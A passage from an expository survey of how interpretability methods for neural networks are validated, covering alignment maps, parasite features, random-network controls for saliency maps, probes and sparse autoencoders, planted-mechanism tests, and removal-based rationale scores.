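She does not know in advance which part of the activations holds the carry. It may not be a set of individual units, because trained networks tend to spread a piece of information over many units that also hold other information. The alignment map φ deals with this. It is an invertible function that turns the layer's d activations into d new numbers, some of which the researcher reserves for the carry. She swaps the reserved numbers and applies the inverse function to get back to ordinary activations:

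h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the carry's entries taken from φ(h_source)).

Here the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, each variable must have its own units. If φ is a rotation, a variable can lie along any direction in activation space. A non-linear φ, such as a small reversible neural network, allows far more complicated ways of storing a variable.

Researchers find φ by training it. In distributed alignment search, a common procedure, they freeze the network and adjust φ over many swaps until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Success on those swaps is expected because φ was trained on them, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy on held-out swaps.

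The method can find structure that a search through individual units misses. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned a version of the shapes-and-faces puzzle. Researchers could not match sets of its units to the three-step algorithm's intermediate results, but they found those results by applying a rotation.

### What a flexible map can do on its own

The second circuit for that puzzle records whether the shapes match, but its output doesn't depend on this record. The output copies an answer that the circuit computes in one step. Suppose both pairs match, so the circuit records "yes" for both the shape match and the answer. If the circuit followed the three-step algorithm, swapping in "no" for the shape match would change the answer to "no". The answer stays "yes", so the swap correctly shows that the circuit doesn't follow that algorithm.

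Geiger and colleagues give a translation under which the swap succeeds. It re-expresses the circuit's two values as "shapes match" and "faces match". The second can be computed because the faces match exactly when the shape record and the answer agree. The circuit's state becomes "shapes: yes, faces: yes", and the swap changes it to "shapes: no, faces: yes". Translating back gives the answer "no", which the circuit copies to its output. Every other swap works too. The circuit still never compares the two results, since the translation does that.

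A linear map could not do this with the same two values, because it shifts the activations by an amount that depends only on the difference between the source's activations and the base's. Here the same difference would have to change "yes" to "no" for one base and "no" to "yes" for another.

The 2025 theorem of Sutter and colleagues, that a sufficiently complicated map can match any network with any algorithm for the task, has five assumptions:

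- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network reaches its answers, and they are fairly easy to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, meet the second condition with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding.

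The proof works because swaps produce combinations of values that no ordinary input produces. There are only countably many such combinations, but uncountably many settings of the activations lead to any given output, so φ can send each combination to an unused setting that gives the output the algorithm requires. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that training could find this map.

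Even non-linear maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for a numerical version of the puzzle stores a copy of the first item and computes everything else in one step. For this algorithm, accuracy stayed around 50%. The map could memorise 1,000 training swaps, exceeding 99% accuracy on them, but it had too little capacity to memorise 1,280,000, and its accuracy on that training set did not exceed 55%.

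Other maps were much easier to find. The network for this puzzle had three layers of 16 units and answered over 99% of problems correctly. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply at the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer held the two intermediate results there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so a researcher's conclusion about where the network holds a variable would depend on the map she chose. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy, on a task with only two possible answers.

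Sutter and colleagues then tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the two-name task. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in a single internal variable whether the first or the second person reappears as the giver, and outputs the other name. Replacing this variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the first person reappears should change "Juana" to "Kristi".

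Non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on held-out swaps in randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though these models could not do the task. Only the two larger models learned the task during training. Maps could still align the two smaller ones with the algorithm after training, though less accurately than before. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training.

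### New sentences and new names

These scores were on held-out data, so the maps had done more than memorise particular swaps. In the language-model experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names in common. Even complex maps then failed on the randomly initialised network, but on the trained network a non-linear map still scored 100% and a linear one scored reasonably high.

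The random network probably keeps every name distinct but treats sentences about Juana and sentences about anyone else in unrelated ways, so the map must learn each name separately. In the trained network, the difference between "the first person reappears" and "the second person reappears" may take much the same form whatever the names are. Sutter and colleagues say only that success on the random network may depend on the overlap in names, but having to learn each name separately would explain such a dependence.

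Both tests used inputs held out from fitting the map. The original split showed that the map worked on new sentences with familiar names, but a network that had learned nothing could also pass that test. The new split tested whether the map worked for names in general. An algorithm that tracks which person reappears should work for any two people, and only the new split tests that part of the claim.

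The evidence comes from one task and one size of model. It distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, but does not show that the trained network uses the proposed variable. A failure to align a network can also be ambiguous. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the original experiment on five other training runs of the same model, they failed to align one network even though it had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

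### Whether limits on maps are principled

A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while a flexible map may find a variable that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They noticed that as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, the linear map's accuracy tracked the model's own, while the eight-layer map's was high throughout. They therefore lean towards linear maps, but say they cannot formally justify this. They advise researchers to choose the type of map case by case.

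Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used "triviality" arguments against loose definitions of computation, under which a physical system could count as implementing far too many computations. Geiger and colleagues consider the 2025 theorem an even stronger argument of this kind. They still accept that an unrestricted map establishes implementation in a minimal sense, even for the circuit that copies its answer. Such a map lets a researcher fully control the output in terms of the algorithm's variables, and they find it hard to see what more she could ask for if she only wanted to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs.

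Researchers usually want to predict a system's behaviour from a small sample, including what it will do after more training. Geiger and colleagues argue that this aim justifies limits on the map between network and algorithm. If a network that solved the puzzle with faces now receives arrows, the map will still work only if "the arrows match" ends up where "the faces match" used to be. This is unlikely if the map has nothing to do with how the network works, but a map that follows how the network stores information might predict what it will do. The right limits may differ between brains and artificial networks.

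This gives a reason for the limits but doesn't settle what they should be. Geiger and colleagues support linear maps by citing work in which variables found with such maps helped predict how language models would handle altered tasks, such as a price comparison with the price in Turkish lira. They also know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, as noted earlier, read the literature differently, so they would expect a linear limit to have greater drawbacks. The experiment with new names supports the emphasis on prediction but doesn't particularly support linearity, since testing with new names exposed the random network even when the map was non-linear.

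### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. For example, if a language model makes English verbs agree with their subjects in number, we can add a unit that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Nothing later in the network uses this unit, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still make it look as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

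When researchers swap one variable under a linear map, the activations become

h′ = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w.

The term in angle brackets is the difference between the source and the base along a direction r, and the swap adds that multiple of a direction w to the base. As an example, each state can be described by two numbers: the value of the extra unit, and the position along the direction that sets the verb, which is negative for singular and positive for plural. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), since both are singular. If r picks out the extra unit and w is (1, 1), then swapping from "the woman" into "the man" gives a difference of 2 and moves the state from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which makes the verb plural. Two masculine subjects don't differ along r, so swapping between them changes nothing.

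Testing the model on ordinary sentences would reveal this illusion, because the model still uses a singular verb with "the woman". Such tests would not help if the false algorithm also gave the right outputs.

Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It joins a direction that separates inputs into two groups to a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can join the two, even if they are perpendicular, when the groups are far enough apart and each is compact enough. A single rule must push every base across the output threshold when the source comes from the other group, and leave it where it is when the source comes from the same group. A rotation has to use the same direction for r and w, so it cannot amplify a small difference between the groups. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter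 conditions.

Their experiments used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two dimensions, which is barely more flexible than a rotation alone. The first task was to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia-1B, these maps had strong effects on held-out sentences, mostly stronger than those of rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swaps raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold with the new maps and 8-fold with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the best swaps raised the odds 12- to 13-fold with either kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations may have found parasites there too.

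The second task was to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Earlier researchers had tried rotations and failed. The slightly more flexible map, trained on 34,400 pairs of sums, succeeded on held-out pairs. This result could easily be mistaken for the discovery of a real variable, because the algorithm is a sensible way to add and gives correct answers, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had already proposed it.

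Sutter and colleagues then trained maps for a series of absurd algorithms in which the carry changes the answer by anywhere from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With a change of 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. Every version reached at least 96.6%. Since the maps would have made almost any effect of the carry look real, success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses the carry in this way.

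### Telling a parasite from a faithful feature

To see how the carry map worked, Sutter and colleagues chose points across the two-dimensional plane in which it operated, moved a random test prompt to each, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry and sums without one formed separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where moving a prompt there did not change the answer. The answer changed by ±10 only along the perpendicular diagonal. The plane for gender and verbs had the same structure.

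The worked example shows how this can happen. If "the man" moves all the way to the position of "the woman", from (−1, −1) to (1, −1), the verb stays singular. The swap makes the verb plural by moving the state to (1, 1), where neither subject is normally found. The map uses the difference between the clusters to trigger a change it does not normally cause.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on a relationship that the model should have, between the grammatical number of the subject and that of the verb. Each cluster lay in the region that produced its own verb form, and the direction that separated the prompts was not perpendicular to the one that changed the output. This is good evidence that the diagnosis can distinguish the two cases, though it comes from only one faithful feature.

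Sutter and colleagues also removed the two dimensions from Llama and asked it to add. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left it at an average of 99.12% (±0.13) over ten trials. If the model had relied on the two dimensions for the carry, it would probably have made many more errors. But networks can compensate for a missing component, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on them. They could not run this test on the gender task, because the model does not perform that task. They also note that Llama may still represent the carry in a non-linear way that their map did not find.

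Testing a map on new words does not reliably show whether the network uses the proposed algorithm. In another experiment, Llama had to name the sentiment of a sentence that described something with two positive or two negative adjectives. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the sentence's topic control the answer, with entertainment meaning positive and food meaning negative. The training sentences had subjects such as "movie" and "dinner", and the test sentences had "concert" and "breakfast", along with new adjectives. Swaps between the topics still made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other. The topic's control over the answer was imperfect, because swaps within a topic also affected the answer when they should not have.

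This map passed with new vocabulary, although a random Pythia network failed with new names. This is probably because Llama does distinguish food from entertainment and has a direction that changes its answer about sentiment, and both work for words new to the map. Only the connection between them is false, and new vocabulary does not test that connection.

### The dispute over "interpretability illusions"

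According to Sutter and colleagues, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a closely related problem, in which a swap combines two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, because it lies in the null space, the part of the activations that the rest of the network does not use. The other can change the output but is dormant, meaning that it does not vary with the inputs in question. Swapping along a direction between the two changes the output as predicted. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and considered the explanation unfaithful because it depended on the null space.

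Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space, which later layers ignore, does not make an explanation unfaithful. A network may store a real variable in a direction that lies partly in that space, so swapping the whole variable changes some values that have no effect along with others that do.

Wu's point seems right, but it does not answer Sutter and colleagues' objection to parasite features, which is that the separating direction and the steering direction are causally unrelated. This objection does not depend on the null space, because the separating direction can hold information that the network uses for something else, and the steering direction can be one that the network normally uses. They regard Makelov's illusions as a special case of this problem. They also think it damning that a test would accept any pair of directions that meets their theorem's geometric conditions.

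The weak point is the term "causally unrelated", which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They believe two directions generally qualify if they concern unrelated features of the data, or if moving along one does not affect the output threshold set by the other. The first condition relies on prior plausibility. It works for gender and verb number because we already know that English does not connect them. It fails for the carry, which has an obvious role in addition, so the case there depends on the geometry, the ablation and the absurd algorithms.

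### For which inputs, and with what certainty

Two proposals from 2026 recommend reporting more than just overall accuracy. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which an algorithm matches a network. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, and connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, so that the division can extend to inputs they did not try.

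Li and colleagues' simplest example is a GPT-2 model trained to compute "(P and Q) or R". At one location inside the model, swaps meant to transfer the final answer succeeded 78% of the time. The group of inputs on which the swaps worked consisted mainly of those where P and Q were not both true. For those inputs the answer is the same as R, so a location that holds only R can look as if it holds the final answer. Since P and Q were each true half the time, such inputs made up about three quarters of the data. Li and colleagues recovered the rest of the algorithm by repeating the procedure.

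They also applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, which had to retrieve details from a list of ten items. The proposed algorithm found an item by its position in the list, but only 24% of input pairs were connected, and the algorithm worked well mainly for the first three positions and the last one. Swaps were 90% accurate on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only position, and 98% accurate when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features.

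A high score within a group can be weak evidence, however. Li and colleagues tested a map meant to isolate the language spoken in a city. It was right on 14.3% of held-out swaps overall, but on about 98% within groups of mainly English-speaking or mainly Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city into another should leave the answer at "English", so a swap that did nothing would pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the map had not captured language in general. The method shows where a match fails, but it would not necessarily expose a map that succeeded on nearly every pair without capturing the mechanism.

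Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the uncertainty in such scores. He treats each one as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average. For 1,000 held-out swaps, the number in the carry experiment, this gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. A margin of one point would take about 18,400 swaps.

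The formula does not hold if the researcher watches the results and stops when they look good, as people often do. Asiaee's simplest correction for this widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to about 9.5 points. Another version, which accounts for how much the scores vary, cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments. Researchers can also focus on interventions they expect to fail, as long as they reweight the results to match the original population. When Asiaee applied the method to circuits in GPT-2 and to simplified digit-recognition networks, it confirmed some high scores but showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

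Stating the population also shows how narrow a claim is. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 tests a weaker claim than swapping it with probability 0.5, and Asiaee treats the two as different quantities. For the random Pythia network, sentences with familiar names and those with new names would likewise be different populations, and a narrow margin for the first would give no information about the second.

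## Control experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers have no correct explanation of an ordinary trained network to check a method's output against. They can instead test the method on a network they already know something about. One option is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism the method reports is a false finding, as when alignment maps matched untrained Pythia models to an algorithm. The other option is to plant a mechanism, by building a system or training one on a specially designed task, and see whether the method finds it.

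### Saliency maps on random networks

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as a picture of the pixels' scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of making them. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. At each step they made a new map for the same image and compared it with the original map. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal, whereas an edge detector's output would stay the same because it depends only on the image.

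Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps made from plain gradients and those from GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps, and those of Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

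The results for two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. If four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the gradients 3, −2, 5 and −4, their scores are 0, 0, 5 and −4. If random weights change the gradients to −1, 6, −5 and 4, the scores become 0, 0, −5 and 4. Both non-zero scores have changed sign, but a picture that shows only the size of each score looks the same. In the experiments, the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, while the unsigned maps of a bird still showed its outline.

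Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks got more than 95% of the training images right by memorising them, but could only guess on new ones. An explanation that stays the same after the labels are shuffled can't depend on the relationship between images and labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided Backprop maps also changed, but they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken one for an explanation of a working classifier.

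### Disputes over the saliency results

A saliency map that stays the same when a random network replaces the trained one may be correct for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an image from the standard set of handwritten digits contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. The choice of task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests.

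To separate the two, Yona and Greenfeld trained a network on a different task, telling intact digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. For intact digits, Guided Backprop's maps of this network were clearly different from its maps of a random one. The method therefore depends on the weights for at least some tasks, which refutes the claim that it is insensitive to the model in general. But its maps barely changed with the weights in ordinary digit and photograph classifiers, so the result is less reassuring for someone who wants to debug one of those.

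Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way researchers score the change. SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, is close to zero when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned random noise would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well. Guided Backprop did worse than gradients on this control, but it did much better when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured the effect on the prediction.

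Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay much the same after weights are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to grass, no set of weights in the layers above can make the output depend on the grass. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. They prove that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights. Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer in such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so its explanations should not have changed much either.

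Binder and colleagues conclude that the control can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but cannot be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, because a larger change in the maps might mean that the method depends more on the learned weights, or only that it is noisier.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs and reported that both made the test more reliable. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other avoids comparing the maps pixel by pixel, and asks whether they become more complex when all the weights are random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the score as

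[ξ(random) − ξ(trained)] / ξ(trained),

where ξ is the complexity of a map. As *REPEAT* (2024) explains, the idea is that a trained network's maps should be focused and a random network's should be scattered, with higher entropy. If the entropy is 4 for the trained network and 5 for the random one, the score is 0.25. A method that always returned noise would score about 0, so noise no longer helps. But the repair adds an assumption of its own, that a trained network relies on a compact part of the image. A classifier that used the whole background might get a low score from a faithful method.

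### Probes on random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and runs a similar experiment on a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights.

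The random model processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The analysis averaged the activations over each sentence and found the main directions of variation among these averages in each layer. It then tested whether position along each direction correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, as expected, since about one in twenty tests of pure noise will give such a result. A standard correction for multiple tests should leave none of them significant.

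A probe trained on the same activations predicted sentiment with some success on held-out sentences, although the network was random and had learned nothing. This is probably because a random network still gives different words different activations. If "dreadful" produces a recognisable pattern, the probe can learn that the pattern goes with bad reviews. The probe has then found real information, but that information was already in the input, and the network's processing added nothing useful.

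John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed a related problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They kept the trained network but gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so high accuracy shows that the probe can memorise them. They subtracted this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. The control task measures how much the probe can learn by itself, while a random network shows how much of the result would remain without the network's training.

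### From a control to a significance test

A comparison with one random network could come out either way by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that uses many. The researcher chooses a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, and runs the whole method on the trained network and on B random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1),

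where T is the trained network's score. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The trained network has to beat all 20 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because a single random network that does as well raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks the minimum is about 0.0099.

The test controls false positives for any number of random networks, but with only a few, the smallest possible p-value is too large to be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Someone who probes 12 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to reach significance.

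*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. In a second task, identifying each word's part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat always giving the most common answer. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words before the first layer.

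The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them had random weights. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the activations after the last random layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better, so training those layers had made the coordinates easier to predict. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that was already in the embeddings.

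An explanation can score better on the trained network than on random networks and still be false. In the A-and-B example, the explanation "it uses A" is false but predicts the model's output on all 1,000 ordinary inputs. It would predict the outputs of most random networks badly, so with 20 of them it would probably reach p = 0.048. The test can show that the score doesn't come from the input, the architecture or the method alone, but it can't distinguish between explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

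### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature based on examples of text that activate it. A language model then uses the description to judge where the feature is active in other examples. If its judgments are accurate enough, the feature counts as interpretable.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions, including the models before training. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest model, whose random versions scored relatively low.

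In another version, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring procedure did not give everything a high score. The random models apparently did well because each word still had a consistent embedding, and the layers above preserved enough of it for the autoencoder to pick out.

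A measure of how many different words activate a feature supports this. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words. In the random models, most features in both early and late layers responded to only one word or a few. A description such as "active on the word *serendipitous*" can be accurate for such a feature, so a high score is not evidence that the network learned something. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple computation a random network performs. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and the difference in the range of words suggests that autoencoders do find more.

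A 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues), used trained networks, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. Korznikov and colleagues fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more.

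The milder version scored within about 0.03 of a fully trained autoencoder on interpretability, and did at least as well when researchers used the features to edit facts, such as the country the model gives for Paris. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the usual measures aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But a direction can turn by about 37 degrees and still have a similarity of 0.8. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the milder version is a poor substitute for a random autoencoder.

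The fully fixed versions are more informative. The score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62 with random directions and 0.72 to 0.74 with full training, so this measure reflects some of what the decoder learned. Probing did not show this difference, and at one setting a probe that used only the best feature for each concept was 70% accurate with either autoencoder, where guessing would give 50%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among so many features (73,728 here), some will match a concept by chance.

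### Planted objects and shortcuts

Tests on a random network can show that a finding is false, but they can't show that a method correctly identifies a mechanism. To test that, researchers need a network with a mechanism they already know. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit. Each was 99% accurate on new pictures, which would hardly be possible without using the relevant object. Gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

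They did the same with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. The trained network was about 77% accurate, and both methods highlighted the espresso. For networks without this training, the maps highlighted both pictures. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye. The design also establishes only which object the network must use, not which features of that object it relies on, such as a rectangle's corners or its area.

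Yona and Greenfeld also knew which shortcut to look for, whereas someone debugging a real classifier may not know that it has learned one. Adebayo and three colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image classifiers to rely on planted artifacts and tested whether explanations would reveal the artifact to a user who didn't know about it. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the artifact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artifact when it did not. A map that seems to confirm a suspected shortcut is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and a map that shows nothing odd gives little reason to think the model has no shortcut.

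### Planted features for autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 features to learn, with about 20 active at a time, so their settings allowed a correct answer.

When all the planted features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. One of the three, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation.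 TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. It is less clear whether autoencoders fail this badly in practice. In a smaller artificial test with a different setup, Heap and colleagues found near-perfect recovery when the autoencoder had enough features and a suitable penalty for using too many at once. Korznikov and colleagues also planted features that occur independently of each other, unlike the features in a language model. They argue that a more realistic test could only be harder, which is plausible, but correlations would also change which solutions training tends to produce, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

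### Tests of the metrics themselves

Planted mechanisms can also show whether a metric distinguishes right explanations from wrong ones. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, including a gas of moving particles (explained by the gas laws), a population of predators and prey, an old microprocessor and a small transformer. For each system, they wrote by hand the map from its parts to the explanation's variables, along with altered versions in which the explanation no longer held. They tested more than 30 metrics on the valid and invalid pairs.

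Metrics that compare only outputs, information content or sensitivity to inputs did not reliably separate the two. Metrics based on interventions did better, and the best was the causal abstraction error, which Méloux and colleagues introduced. In a circuit of transistors, for example, the explanation might treat a voltage above some threshold as a 1. To compute the error, a researcher sets one of the explanation's variables to 1, sets the matching part of the circuit to a random voltage above the threshold, and runs both. She then translates the circuit's result into the explanation's terms and measures how far it is from the explanation's prediction. The causal abstraction error is the average difference over many such interventions.

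Some of the interventions also scramble parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If the omission is correct, scrambling them should make no difference. Interventions of this kind ruled out the one-node circuits in the network with P and Q.

Méloux and colleagues designed six pairs of explanations, one valid and one wrong, in which the wrong one was especially hard to detect. The causal abstraction error detected all six, and a version that never scrambled the omitted parts detected four. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for alignment maps, detected two. But in one of the six cases, scrambling also raised the error of the valid explanation, so more interventions were needed to tell the two apart.

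For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough. The number needed depends mainly on how often the wrong explanation gives a wrong prediction. Méloux and colleagues showed this with transformers that rank the items in a list. The wrong explanation they tested failed only when the first item was the smallest, which happens in 1/ℓ of lists with ℓ items. The number of interventions needed to detect the error 95% of the time grew in proportion to ℓ, at about 2.5ℓ by their calculation. Detecting an explanation that fails on one input in 1,000 would therefore take thousands of tests, however small the network.

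The perfect result on the six cases is less impressive than it sounds, because Méloux and colleagues chose failures that only show up under intervention, the kind causal abstraction is meant to catch, and judged validity by the same theory. A researcher with a different idea of a good explanation might have planted different failures. The comparison with interchange intervention accuracy is more persuasive, because that metric comes from the same theory and still missed four of the six.

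The only neural networks among the ten systems are transformers whose weights were compiled directly from a short program rather than learned. Méloux and colleagues therefore knew where each variable was and could write the map by hand. In a trained language model, someone has to search for the map, and redundant pathways may make several maps look equally good. The causal abstraction error is computed from a map chosen beforehand, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

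## Removal experiments: deleting or keeping what an explanation marks as important

Researchers often test an explanation of an ordinary trained model by deleting the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, or deleting everything else, and seeing how the output changes. Unlike tests on planted mechanisms, this doesn't require already knowing how the model works.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

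DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for rationales in text. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the input x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone),

where m always refers to the label predicted for the full input. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model becomes less confident without it. It also has a low sufficiency score, because the model stays confident when it sees nothing else. (The name is unfortunate, since a lower score means a more sufficient rationale.)

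Suppose a classifier assigns a 0.90 probability that this film review is positive: "The critics loved this wonderful film. I doubted them, but they were right." One explanation marks "wonderful film" as the rationale, and another marks "but they were right".

| Rationale | Score with the rationale alone | Score without the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
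|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful film" | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "but they were right" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

"Wonderful film" scores better on sufficiency because it is almost enough by itself for a positive label, but deleting it has little effect because the critics' praise is still there. "But they were right" scores better on comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves the review ending in doubt and changes the label, although those four words alone are weak evidence about a film. Similarly, in the small network with nodes P and Q, P alone was enough to produce the output, but removing P changed nothing.

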